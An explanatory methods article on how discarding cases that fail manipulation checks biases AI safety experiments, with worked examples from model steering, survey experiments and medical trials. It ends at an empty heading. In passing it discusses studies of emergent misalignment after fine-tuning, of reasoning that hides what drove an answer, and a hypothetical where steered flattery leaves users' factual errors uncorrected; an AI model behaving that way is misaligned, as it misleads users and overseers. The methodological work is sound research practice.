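# Selection bias from filtering on manipulation checks in AI safety experiments

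## What a manipulation check is and how it becomes a filter

A manipulation check measures whether an experimental treatment had the immediate effect the researchers intended. A psychologist who has volunteers write about something they are grateful for, to test whether gratitude makes people generous, will usually also ask how grateful they feel. Experiments on large language models use similar checks. A second model, called a judge, scores whether each answer shows the trait the researchers tried to induce, or whether it makes sense at all. The check becomes a filter when researchers discard the cases that fail it, as they often do in both fields. This can bias the comparison between treated and untreated cases, because the treatment may have influenced which cases fail.

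### An example from the dictator game

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tried to make a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, more altruistic by steering it, which means adding a vector to its internal activations while it writes. The model then played the dictator game, in which one player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to another. It gave 15 dollars on average without steering and as much as 55 with the altruism vector at a strength of 3. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, also rated each response for altruism from 0 to 100.

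Sun and Zhang did not filter the games on that rating, though they had earlier used a cut-off of 50 to choose the examples from which they built the vector. Suppose someone applied the same cut-off to the games and measured giving only in the steered runs that scored 50 or more, reasoning that steering had not worked in the others. In an invented example, 80 of 100 steered runs pass and give 65 dollars on average, while the 20 that fail give 15. The average over all 100 is still 55 dollars, which is 40 more than the unsteered model's 15. Counting only the runs that passed would raise the reported difference to 50 dollars.

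That 50 is hard to interpret. The vector's effect on giving is 40. The 50 also isn't the effect on runs that are receptive to the vector, because the unsteered group still contains runs of every kind, and we can't identify which of them would have sounded altruistic under steering.

Another problem is that the judge reads the same text that contains the gift. Sun and Zhang point out that in the prisoner's dilemma the judge rates any defection as unaltruistic, so the rating mostly tracks how often the model cooperates. Filtering on that rating would remove the responses that defect, so the steered model would appear to cooperate nearly every time.

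### Terms and notation

The notation comes from *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019). A unit is what a researcher assigns to a condition and then measures: a prompt, a single run of a model on a prompt, a trained model, or a person. The treatment, Z, is the condition, and the units under one condition form an arm. S is the result of the manipulation check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Y is the outcome, the behaviour being studied. In the dictator game, the unit is a run, Z is 1 with the vector and 0 without it, and Y is the number of dollars given.

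S is also a post-treatment variable, which is a variable measured after assignment that the treatment could have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the example of a civic education programme in a school. The programme cannot affect a student's interest in politics measured beforehand, but it can affect interest measured afterwards, even though that interest may seem like a fixed trait.

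Every unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what it would do under treatment, and Y(0), what it would do without. The check has potential results as well, S(1) and S(0). For one imaginary run of the dictator game they might be:

| Condition | Would the run pass? | Dollars it would give |
|---|---|---|
| No steering (z = 0) | S(0) = 1 | Y(0) = 15 |
| Steering (z = 1) | S(1) = 0 | Y(1) = 20 |

S(0) is 1 because the imagined rule tests only steered runs and passes all unsteered ones. The vector raises this run's gift by 5 dollars, which is too little to pass the judge's check. A researcher assigns the run to only one arm, and so sees only one of the rows. The filter removes the run if it is assigned to the steered arm and keeps it otherwise.

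An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including for which units and how failures count. The usual one is the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over every assigned unit, whether or not it passed the check. Random assignment makes it easy to estimate, since it equals the plain difference between the arms:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

The filtered estimate is the same difference computed only on units that passed:

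E[Y | Z = 1, S = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0, S = 1]

Researchers who report the second quantity rarely name its estimand. Aronow and colleagues had to supply one, and chose the average effect among units that would pass the check in every arm. The run in the table would not pass in every arm, but it still counts towards the filtered estimate whenever it is not steered.

### Why researchers want checks

The best reason to run a manipulation check is that a null result is ambiguous without one. The treatment may have no effect on the outcome, or it may not have changed what it was meant to change. Walsh and Barkett (2026) faced this problem in *Representation Without Control*, which draws on a finding from behavioural economics that people take more risk after a paper loss, while the account is still open, than after a settled loss, which closes it. They found a direction in the activations of Gemma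 3 4B that separates open accounts from closed ones, and steered along it while the model chose wagers. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength they tried.

Walsh and Barkett then had the model classify each scenario as "realized" or "paper". Steering raised the share of "realized" answers from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 12.0 percent. This test used a slightly different version of the vector, and some prompts contained the instruction twice, so they treat it as diagnostic only. Even so, the null result seems partly due to the vector's weak effect on the model.

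Checks can also show that a treatment was too strong. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questionnaires in the personas of 100 real people. When the model first wrote about a grateful memory, its rating of the induced emotion averaged 4.85 on a seven-point scale. Steering towards gratitude without the writing task raised the rating from 3.85 at zero strength to 6.19 at the highest strength. The strongest steering therefore induced much more of the state than the writing task it was supposed to replace.

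Neither study discarded a run for scoring low on these checks. Reporting a check is harmless because both arms stay as random assignment left them, but dropping the failures changes the makeup of each arm. This practice is common. Aronow and colleagues confirmed that 59 articles and 36 dissertations in the social sciences had done it. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that about a quarter dropped cases on criteria that the treatment might have affected.

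A check can also misclassify individual units. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, distinguish attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading carefully and can come before the treatment, from manipulation checks, which can only come after it. Careless respondents can pass either kind by luck, and respondents who absorbed the treatment can still answer the question wrong. In an experiment on spotting false news that they reanalyse, about 82 percent of treated respondents passed each of three comprehension questions taken individually, but only 66 percent passed all three.

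A judge model with a cut-off can make the same kind of error. When Sun and Zhang steered their model towards forgiveness in a trust game, the judge rated its text as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. Those runs would easily pass a check based on the judge's rating.

### Five filters in model experiments

A refusal filter removes answers in which the model declines the request. Many treatments make a model more cautious or more compliant, so they can change which answers pass the filter. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered a model along emotional dimensions and found that a high setting of "dominance", the sense of being in control, produced generic "I cannot answer" replies to safety prompts and sharply reduced the share of valid answers.

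An incoherence filter removes text that a judge finds too garbled to interpret. The filter is useful because it keeps degenerate text from being scored as misaligned, as Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. But steering itself degrades text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that coherence fell steadily as steering strength rose, and approached zero at the largest values.

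A coherence threshold acts as a filter only if answers below it are removed from the denominator. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) removes them. In one experiment, which trains models on a mix of recipes, it also excludes answers that are recipes, which are presumably common because of the training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threshold but counts incoherent answers as not misaligned, so the denominator stays at the 240 answers drawn from each model. This is a composite score, in which answers that fail the check get a stated value instead of being dropped. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) also scores filtered answers as zero, and is one of the few AI papers to give the statistical reason, "avoiding condition-dependent complete-case rates".

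A failed-steering filter keeps only the cases in which the intervention visibly changed the model's behavior. Which prompts pass depends on the treatment almost by definition, since a stronger vector works on prompts where a weaker one fails. According to *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering fails on about a quarter of prompts at standard strengths. Extreme strengths work on nearly all of them but produce off-topic text. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) avoids the filter by measuring success as the share of all responses that are both on target and coherent.

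Researchers use a hint filter when they study whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer. They put a hint about the answer in the prompt, keep the runs in which the model adopts the hinted answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A more obvious hint, or training that makes a model rely more on hints, will change which questions pass the filter.

The last filter removes output that a program cannot parse, such as a questionnaire with missing items. Steering can break the format of an answer as well as change its content. In Fan's gratitude experiment, the share of parseable answers fell from 100 percent at the two lower steering strengths to 97 percent at the next and 72 percent at the highest. Fan warns that results at the highest strength are "conditional on the generations that remained parseable".

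The losses can also be uneven. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two integers in response to each of 648 prompts, 216 written by each of three models. At one steering strength, 106 of Claude Sonnet's prompts produced a malformed answer, compared with 46 and 70 for the other two models' prompts. Sonnet's prompts made up a third of the full set but produced only 26 percent of the well-formed answers. The imbalance mattered little here, because Walsh and Barkett report results with and without the restriction to well-formed answers, and the median change is zero in both cases.

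Parsing failures are also a problem for the ITT effect. A run that never states a dollar amount has no Y to average, so a researcher who wants to count every run must first decide what value of Y to assign it.

### Runs, prompts and trained models

The same rule selects for different things depending on the unit it removes. Dropping single runs selects partly on random variation in sampling. It also shifts weight between prompts, since a prompt on which half the runs fail now counts for half as much. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* averages the repeated answers to each question before comparing conditions, which keeps each question's weight constant. If the paper had dropped failed runs first, each average would have covered only the runs that passed. Retries also filter runs. Fan's procedure regenerates a failed questionnaire, once in the gratitude experiment and up to twice in a companion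 one, so a passing answer can replace a failing one without leaving a gap in the data.

Dropping prompts changes which topics remain in the study, most likely favouring those on which the model was already easy to influence. Dropping a trained model, for example because fine-tuning (further training on a narrow dataset) did not instil the intended trait, removes all of that model's answers, so the results describe only the training runs that worked. Few studies train more than a handful of models per condition, so dropping one or two can change a result considerably.

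Researchers can also use a check to choose among treatments. Vetter and colleagues steer many candidate features, and for each they pick the strength that produces the most misalignment with at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. Their highest misalignment rate, 62 percent, came from one feature in one model at its best strength. In the three other models, the selected features averaged between 2 and 5 percent at their best strengths. Vetter and colleagues publish both figures, but the first is a maximum for a single feature and the second is an average across features.

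### Comparing arms and describing one

Filtering can be appropriate when the goal is to describe one arm of an experiment. For example, someone who wants to know how often a particular model's coherent answers are harmful should look at its coherent answers, because the filter is part of the definition of what they are measuring.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn harmful after narrow fine-tuning, is careful about when it counts refusals. It keeps them in the denominator where refusing is the right response. Where scoring requires comparing an answer with a reference, it excludes them from the denominator and reports the refusal rate separately. The rate that excludes refusals is a good description of what a model writes when it does answer.

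Researchers can mistake the difference between two such rates for the effect of the fine-tuning. If the original model refuses 60 percent of the prompts and the fine-tuned one refuses 10 percent, the original model's rate covers only the 40 percent that this more cautious model answered, while the fine-tuned model's rate covers 90 percent. Part of the difference may therefore come from which requests each rate includes rather than from how either model answers them.

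## How dropping failed checks biases a randomized comparison

A randomized experiment works because nothing about a unit influences which arm it is assigned to. Prompts that tend to provoke harmful answers appear in both arms in roughly equal proportions, as does every other kind of prompt, including kinds the researcher hasn't thought of. If the average outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment must have caused the difference.

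Filtering on a manipulation check can undo the balance that randomization creates between the arms. If the treatment affects which units pass, the treated units that pass are different kinds of units from the control units that pass. Their average outcomes can then differ even if the treatment had no effect on any unit's outcome.

### Four groups of units

Each unit has two potential results on the check, S(0) and S(1). Each result can be a pass or a fail, so units fall into four groups, which statisticians call principal strata.

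| Group | S(0) | S(1) | Control arm after filtering | Treated arm after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-passers | 1 | 1 | kept | kept |
| Control-only passers | 1 | 0 | kept | dropped |
| Treatment-only passers | 0 | 1 | dropped | kept |
| Never-passers | 0 | 0 | dropped | dropped |

*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) uses these groups to analyse medical trials in which some patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. Survival corresponds to passing the check. The treatment can affect whether a patient survives, but it can't affect which group the patient belongs to, because the group depends on what would happen in both arms. A patient who would live with the drug and die without it is in that group before the trial begins. Random assignment therefore balances the four groups across the arms, just as it balances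 age.

Filtering on the observed check result upsets the balance that randomization creates. The treated arm is left with always-passers and treatment-only passers, and the control arm with always-passers and control-only passers. Rubin objects that a causal effect has to compare treated and untreated outcomes for a common set of units. Only the always-passers remain in both arms, and they may make up a different fraction of each.

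The researcher usually can't separate the mixtures. The data look the same whether a treated patient survived because of the drug or would have survived without it.

### A thousand prompts and an effect that isn't there

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system prompt makes a model more harmful. The researcher scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100 and drops answers that a judge model finds incoherent. Suppose also that the system prompt doesn't change how harmful any answer is, but makes answers to some everyday questions less coherent and answers to some questions about crime more coherent.

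| Group | Prompts | Harmfulness in either arm |
|---|---|---|
| Always-passers | 600 | 40 |
| Control-only passers (everyday questions) | 200 | 20 |
| Treatment-only passers (questions about crime) | 200 | 80 |

For simplicity, let the researcher run all 1,000 prompts in both arms. Assigning a random half to each arm would give the same averages, apart from chance. The units that pass have these average scores:

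Control arm: (600 × 40 + 200 × 20) / 800 = 35

Treated arm: (600 × 40 + 200 × 80) / 800 = 50

The filtered estimate is 15 points, so the system prompt appears to make the model considerably more harmful. Without the filter, both arms average 44, so the ITT effect is 0. The effect among always-passers is also 0, since they score 40 in both arms, and no other group of prompts has a true effect of 15 points.

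The filter removed exactly 200 prompts from each arm, leaving a pass rate of 80 percent in both. The equal pass rates did not make the filter safe, because it removed the prompts with the most harmful answers from the control arm and the prompts with the least harmful answers from the treated arm.

### Writing the bias as a formula

The average among passers in each arm is a weighted average of two groups. Subtracting one arm's average from the other's and rearranging gives an expression for the filtered estimate. Let w₁ be the fraction of passers in the treated arm who are treatment-only passers, and w₀ the fraction of passers in the control arm who are control-only passers. Then the filtered estimate equals:

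the effect among always-passers

\+ w₁ × (treated outcome of treatment-only passers − treated outcome of always-passers)

− w₀ × (untreated outcome of control-only passers − untreated outcome of always-passers)

In the example, both fractions are 200/800, or 0.25, so the estimate is 0 + 0.25 × (80 − 40) − 0.25 × (20 − 40) = 15. Ten of the 15 points come from the crime questions that remained only in the treated arm, and five from the everyday questions that remained only in the control arm.

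A bias term is zero if its group is empty, or if that group has the same average outcome as the always-passers in that arm. The two terms can also cancel. If the everyday questions and the crime questions had both scored 60, the passers would have averaged 45 in each arm, and the filtered estimate would have been 0, the correct value. Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist but see no reason to expect them in general.

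The formula omits never-passers because the filter removes them from both arms, but the ITT effect includes them. The filtered estimate and the ITT effect therefore cover different sets of units, so they can differ even when both bias terms are zero.

The bias adds to whatever the treatment really does. If the system prompt in the example also changed every harmfulness score by a fixed amount, the same filter would give these results:

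| True effect on every prompt | Control passers | Treated passers | Filtered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| −15 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| −10 | 35 | 40 | +5 |
| +15 | 35 | 65 | +30 |

If the treatment had instead made the crime questions incoherent and the everyday questions clearer, the bias would have been −15. The filter can therefore create, hide, reverse or double an effect.

Rubin's own numbers, also invented, show a larger reversal. In that trial, 20 percent of patients would survive either way, and the drug raises their quality of life from 700 to 900. Another 40 percent would survive only with the drug, with a quality of life of 600. A further 20 percent would survive only without it, with a quality of life of 800, and the remaining 20 percent would die either way. Treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors average 750, so the drug seems to lower quality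 of life by 50 points, even though it raises it by 200 points among patients who would survive either way. Most of the discrepancy arises because the drug keeps frail patients alive, so their low scores count only in the treated arm.

The formula also covers filters that apply to one arm only, like the imagined rule in the dictator game that tested steered runs and kept every unsteered one. Since all unsteered runs pass, there are no treatment-only passers and w₁ is zero. A fifth of the unsteered runs would have failed if steered, so w₀ is 0.2. If those runs gave 5 dollars on average, the always-passers must have averaged 17.50 without steering to produce the overall average of 15. The effect among always-passers would then be 65 − 17.50 = 47.50 dollars, compared with the 50 that the filter produces. The error is small only because the two kinds of run are fairly alike without steering.

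### The check as a collider

Epidemiologists and political scientists often explain the same bias with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects:

treatment → check result ← unmeasured trait → outcome

The trait is anything about the unit that affects both its chance of passing and its outcome, such as a patient's frailty or how strongly a prompt's topic invites a harmful answer. The check result is a collider, which means a variable that two other variables both cause. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that adjusting for a collider, or selecting on it, can cause bias, whereas a confounder, which causes both the treatment and the outcome, can bias an estimate if the researcher doesn't adjust for it.

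Dropping failed checks biases the comparison when either the treatment or a trait that affects the outcome can help a unit pass. Random assignment makes the treatment and the trait unrelated across all units, but they become related among units that passed, because those that passed without the treatment probably had more of the trait. The difference in outcomes between treated and untreated passers therefore partly reflects the trait.

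Montgomery and colleagues describe this with a threshold model. For example, suppose the trait is normally distributed across prompts, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An untreated prompt passes if its trait is above 0, and a treated one passes if its trait is above −1, because the treatment makes passing easier. Half of the untreated prompts and 84 percent of the treated ones pass. The trait averages 0.80 among untreated passers and 0.29 among treated passers. If each unit of the trait adds 10 points to the outcome, comparing only the passers makes the treatment seem to lower the outcome by about 5 points, even when it has no effect on the outcome.

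Montgomery and colleagues also produced the imbalance in a real experiment. They gave people a short biography of Allison Eid, then a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court, and 1,182 of them answered the main question, which was about keeping her in office. Some versions of the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. The mention of Trump lowered support for keeping her by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then kept only the people who placed Eid within one point of themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. In that group, the mention seemed to raise support by 0.257 points.

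The mention of Trump made Eid look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her in the treated arm were more conservative themselves, averaging 4.63 on the scale against 3.65 in the control arm. They had reported their own ideology before reading the biography, so the treatment could not have changed it. The filter picked different people in each arm. This filter selected on perceived closeness rather than on a manipulation check, but the mechanism is the same.

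Measuring the trait and comparing passers who have the same value of it helps if the trait is the only thing that affects both passing and the outcome. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, show why it may not be enough. In their example, the trait is age, and some patients under 60 survive only if treated. A comparison of survivors under 60 therefore includes those patients only in the treated average. If they differ from other survivors under 60 in some way that affects quality of life, the bias remains.

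Keeping every unit and controlling for the check in a regression doesn't avoid the problem either. Montgomery and colleagues show that, in their model, the resulting bias is a weighted average of the bias among units that passed and the bias among units that failed.

Han (2026) ran into this version of the problem in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han trained a model to write in a different style, which made its answers much shorter, and found that it also gave about 22 percentage points fewer of the warnings that Korean rules call for in investment advice. To test whether shorter answers explained the loss, Han first ran a regression that controlled for length, and the estimated effect of the training changed sign. Han rejected that analysis because length is a post-treatment variable. Han then told each model how long its answers should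 be and compared the models by that assigned length, regardless of how long the answers actually were. At 400 and 800 characters, the style-trained model still gave 3 to 5 percentage points fewer warnings than the original.

### When dropping is harmless

Aronow and colleagues prove that dropping failures does not bias the estimated effect among always-passers if the treatment changes nobody's result on the check. Every unit is then an always-passer or a never-passer, so both bias terms are zero and the filtered estimate equals that effect. The estimate still does not measure the effect among units that fail.

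Researchers can guarantee the condition by running the check before the treatment. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) does this in an experiment on whether a written plan improves the pictures a model draws. The check is whether the model can name the thing a prompt describes. The researchers ask once per prompt, in a separate call before any arm, and use the same answer for every arm. Keeping only the prompts with correct answers therefore leaves the same prompts with and without a plan.

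The selection must still apply to both arms. On the correctly named prompts, pictures averaged 1.266 when the model first wrote down its own name for the thing and 0.940 when it drew without a plan, so the effect was 0.326. Over all prompts, pictures drawn without a plan averaged only 0.874, because things the model can name are easier to draw. Using that average as the baseline would have raised the apparent effect to 0.392.

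When the check comes after the treatment, the data can disprove the condition that the treatment changes nobody's check result, but cannot confirm it. If the condition held, random assignment would give both arms the same pass rate apart from chance, so a clear difference in pass rates means that the treatment changed some results.

Han applies this reasoning to another part of the same study, which used ambiguous questions about social groups. The correct answer is "unknown", but the model sometimes picks a group. The original model did so on 18.6 percent of the questions, the style-trained models slightly more often, and the models with added safety training much less often. The share of these picks that matched a stereotype barely changed. Han does not conclude that the model's underlying preference for stereotypes stayed the same, because each training method changed which questions led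 the model to pick a group. That caution is right, because analyzing only those questions can hide a real change in preference or create a false one.

Equal pass rates do not establish the condition, as the 1,000 prompts show. Aronow and colleagues prove this with a smaller example, which has three equally large groups and an outcome of 0 or 1 that the treatment never changes. The treatment-only passers all have an outcome of 1, and the control-only passers and always-passers all have 0. Two thirds of the units pass in each arm, but the passers average 1/2 with the treatment and 0 without it. (The published proof gives the difference as −1/2, apparently a sign error.) When they replicated a survey on nuclear weapons, they also found that two arms had similar failure rates but that very different people failed in each.

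Equal pass rates would be reassuring if the treatment could change results on the check in only one direction. If it can turn passes into fails but never fails into passes, there are no treatment-only passers, and equal rates mean that there are no control-only passers either. Researchers would need to defend that assumption for each check. A steering vector that makes most answers less coherent may still make a few more coherent, and a system prompt can easily make a model refuse some requests and accept others.

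Comparing the passers on characteristics measured before the treatment has the same limits. If passers in one arm have longer prompts, or more prompts on a certain topic, the treatment must have affected who passed. If the comparison shows no such difference, the passers may still differ in something the researcher did not measure. In the 1,000-prompt example, comparing prompt length would show no difference if everyday questions and crime questions were equally long. Montgomery and colleagues add that a statistical test may miss a real imbalance, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the arms are alike.

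Language models complicate the condition, because the same prompt can pass on one sample and fail on the next. If each prompt has the same chance of passing in both arms, the mix of prompts stays balanced after filtering. But the filter can still select among the answers to a single prompt. If the treatment makes a prompt's harmful answers more likely to pass and its harmless answers less likely to pass, the prompt's pass rate may stay the same, but the average harmfulness of its passing answers will change.

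### Pass rates and sample size

The risk of bias grows as more units fail. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for how far a filter moves the average of a single arm:

average among passers − average among all units = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

Here Cov(Y, S) is the covariance between the outcome and the check result, and P(S = 1) is the pass rate. Since S is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side can also be written as:

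failure rate × (average among passers − average among failures)

Dropping failed checks shifts each arm's average by the fraction of prompts dropped times the difference between the kept and dropped averages. In the 1,000-prompt example, the control arm's average shifts by 0.2 × (35 − 80) = −9, from 44 to 35. The treated arm's average shifts by 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 6, from 44 to 50. The filtered estimate is therefore 6 − (−9) = 15 higher than the ITT effect.

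The formula shows that dropping failed units can move the estimate only slightly when few units fail. On a scale from 0 to 100, dropping the failures from an arm with a 2 percent failure rate shifts that arm's mean by at most 2 points, so two such arms can together move the estimate at most 4 points away from the ITT effect. With a failure rate of 30 percent in each arm, the limit is 60 points. Actual shifts will usually be much smaller, but a researcher who has discarded the failed units' outcomes cannot check this.

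Some published analyses of written reasoning use only problems that the model originally got right. Pan and Pan measured the effect of this filter by keeping the outcomes it would drop. They gave models arithmetic problems, edited a step, and recorded whether the answer changed as it should. Applying the filter to 1,000 problems answered by the model GLM-5.3 raised the measured rate of appropriate changes by 7.4 percentage points, and the rate also rose in the three other model deployments they tested. The filter could raise the rate by favouring easy problems, but differences in the number of operations, their measure of difficulty, accounted for only 42.8 percent of the GLM-5.3 shift. Adjusting for that measure would therefore have left most of the shift in place.

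If the filter shifted both arms by the same 7.4 points, it would not bias the comparison between them. But there is no particular reason to expect equal shifts in two models with different accuracy, and unequal shifts would distort the comparison.

Aronow and colleagues reach the same conclusion about failure rates by simulating experiments with 1,000 units and no treatment effect, in which treatment-only passers had higher outcomes than always-passers and control-only passers had lower ones. The bias grew as failure rates rose, even when the rates were equal in both arms. It also grew as the units that would fail in one arm overlapped less with those that would fail in the other.

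Suppose that, in their set-up, one of the two partly passing groups has outcomes 10 points above those of the always-passers and the other has outcomes 10 points below. Suppose also that whether a unit passes in one arm gives no information about whether it would pass in the other. With a pass rate of 90 percent in each arm, the bias is 2 points, and with a pass rate of 60 percent it is 8. If exactly the same units would fail in both arms, the bias is zero at any pass rate.

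Collecting more data does not reduce the bias. With 500 of the example's prompts in each arm, about 400 would pass in each, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the filtered estimate would run from roughly 13 to 17. With a hundred times as many prompts, it would run from 14.8 to 15.2. The interval measures only sampling uncertainty, so it narrows around 15 even though the true effect is 0. Large samples are easy to collect from a language model, so an experiment can easily produce a very narrow interval that excludes the true effect.

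## What survey experiments and medical trials have shown

Researchers can measure the effect of filtering in a real study only if they keep the outcomes of participants who fail the check. Most don't, because they expect those outcomes to be noise. *To be or not to be in the sample?* (2020), on experiments in accounting, notes that some methodologists recommend removing these participants to increase statistical power, while others warn that this threatens randomization. The first group reasons that people who never took in the treatment behave as if untreated and dilute its effect. In studies that kept participants who failed, they usually differed from the rest in ways that mattered for the outcome.

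### A survey about nuclear weapons

In 2013 the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey experiment on whether Americans reject nuclear weapons on principle or judge them by how well they work. Participants read an article saying that Al Qaeda had obtained weapons-grade uranium at a laboratory in Syria and meant to use it against the United States. In three versions of the article, a nuclear strike was 90 percent effective and a conventional strike was 90, 70 or 45 percent effective. Support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike became less effective, but the 45 percent version was the only one in which a clear majority both approved of a nuclear strike and preferred it.

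For their manipulation check, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked respondents whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. They dropped all respondents whose answers did not match the version they had been given to read.

Aronow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,733 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recorded everyone's opinions, including those of people who failed the manipulation check, and weighted the 2,730 usable responses to resemble the original sample. The original pattern reappeared when they dropped participants who had failed, but when they included everyone, support in the 70 percent version was practically indistinguishable from support in the 45 percent version. A moderate advantage was therefore enough to persuade people, which is stronger evidence against a nuclear taboo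 than the original study reported.

The people whose removal changed the result had read the 70 percent version and answered that nuclear weapons were much more effective. They may not have misread anything, since a gap of 20 points can reasonably seem large when the target is a terrorist's uranium. People who think so are probably also more willing to approve a nuclear strike. The filter removed them from the 70 percent arm, but similar people stayed in the 45 percent arm because "much more effective" was the right answer there. This made the difference between the two arms look bigger than it was.

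The replication also supplies the data behind the warning about equal pass rates. In two arms, similar shares of participants failed (6.4 and 7.5 percent), but women made up 24.9 percent of those who failed in one arm and 63.7 percent in the other. The two groups also differed in party, religion, region and race. If participants were split equally among the experiment's five versions, these groups contained only about 35 and 41 people, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference in the share of women.

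The bias may have been larger in the original survey than in the replication. Aronow and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers, who tend to be more attentive than representative samples, and offered them a chance at a $100 bonus for passing the manipulation check. They could not confirm this difference because they did not know how many people the original study dropped.

### A check that picked up existing beliefs

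In the nuclear survey, the main finding held after filtering. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2022) describes a case in which dropping participants who failed the check produced support for a hypothesis that is probably false. Participants read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity and were then asked which one it had described. Their answers reflected what they already believed about the economy, even though the question was only about the story.

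This could happen if people who only skim the story guess the answer from their own view of the economy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the outcome is distrust of government on a scale from 0 to 100. Pessimists about the economy score 60 and optimists score 40, whichever story they read. Careful readers always pass the check, and skimmers answer it with what they already believed.

| Participants | Share of each arm | Distrust | Decline story | Prosperity story |
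|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pessimists | 30% | 60 | kept | kept |
| Careful optimists | 30% | 40 | kept | kept |
| Skimming pessimists | 20% | 60 | kept | dropped |
| Skimming optimists | 20% | 40 | dropped | kept |

Before filtering, both arms average 50 on distrust. Among the 80 percent of each arm who pass the check, the decline arm averages 52.5 and the prosperity arm 47.5, so reading about decline seems to raise distrust by 5 points.

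The bias grows with the number of skimmers. If everyone skimmed, the filter would leave only pessimists in one arm and only optimists in the other. The estimate would be 20 points, the same difference between pessimists and optimists that an opinion poll would find. The filter thus mixes an existing correlation into the estimated effect. Researchers often test whether a belief causes an attitude because the two are already correlated in surveys, and in that case the bias favours their hypothesis.

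Scoring a trait with a judge model can lead to the same mistake, because the score doesn't distinguish a trait the treatment produced from one the tested model would have shown anyway. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards flattery to see whether flattery makes it leave users' factual errors uncorrected. In 40 of 100 prompts, the user shares their own creative work. Without steering, the model flatters on those 40 and leaves half of the errors uncorrected. On the other 60, it doesn't flatter and leaves 10 percent uncorrected.

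Suppose the steering vector does nothing. The judge still finds flattery in the 40 steered answers about creative work. If the researcher keeps only those answers, the steered model leaves 50 percent of errors uncorrected, compared with 26 percent for the unsteered model over all 100 prompts, so the vector appears to raise the rate by 24 points.

Running the judge on the unsteered answers would expose the problem, since 40 of those would pass too. A better check would measure how much the flattery score rose compared with the unsteered answer to the same prompt. But dropping the prompts where it didn't rise would still favour prompts on which the model is easy to steer.

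### How often published experiments do this

Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published between 2012 and 2014 and found the problem in 35. Eleven dropped or selected cases using a variable that the treatment might have affected, 16 controlled for such a variable in a regression, and eight did both. In nine articles, the authors' own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable. The nuclear weapons survey is one of the 35.

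The count measures how many studies risked bias, not how many reached a wrong conclusion. One article dropped seven of its 248 participants for not following instructions, and Montgomery and colleagues accept that this probably made little difference.

In their own experiment on the judge Allison Eid, the estimated effect of mentioning Donald Trump depended heavily on the analysis. Keeping only the people who felt ideologically close to her reversed the effect, and keeping only those who felt further away more than doubled it, from −0.214 to −0.460. When the researchers kept everyone and controlled for ideological distance, the estimate shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. Because this estimate is biased, it can't show that Trump's name hurt Eid only by making her seem more conservative.

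Montgomery and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory game that Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber published in 2015. Citizens in a group paid into a common pot, an authority could penalize one of them, and the citizens could then help or hinder the authority. The experiment varied whether the authority earned a salary or a share of the penalties, and how much the citizens knew about each other's contributions. The original analysis excluded cases in which the authority targeted a citizen who had contributed when another had not. The treatments affected how often such cases occurred, even though excluding them may seem like removing players who misunderstood the game.

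| Estimated effect on support for the authority (standard error) | All cases | Cases dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from penalties, full information | −1.055 (0.438) | −0.657 (0.366) |
| Pay from penalties, limited information | −0.368 (0.347) | −0.789 (0.571) |
| Limited information, salaried authority | −0.575 (0.369) | −0.742 (0.409) |
| Limited information, authority paid from penalties | 0.112 (0.416) | −0.874 (0.537) |

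Dropping the cases weakened the one clear effect and made the other three look more negative. With the original study's controls for behaviour in earlier rounds added, the third effect became significant at the 5 percent level. The standard errors are large, so this reanalysis mainly shows that the conclusions depended on the filter. The Eid experiment is better evidence of bias because the researchers also showed the imbalance between the arms.

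### Patients who took their placebo

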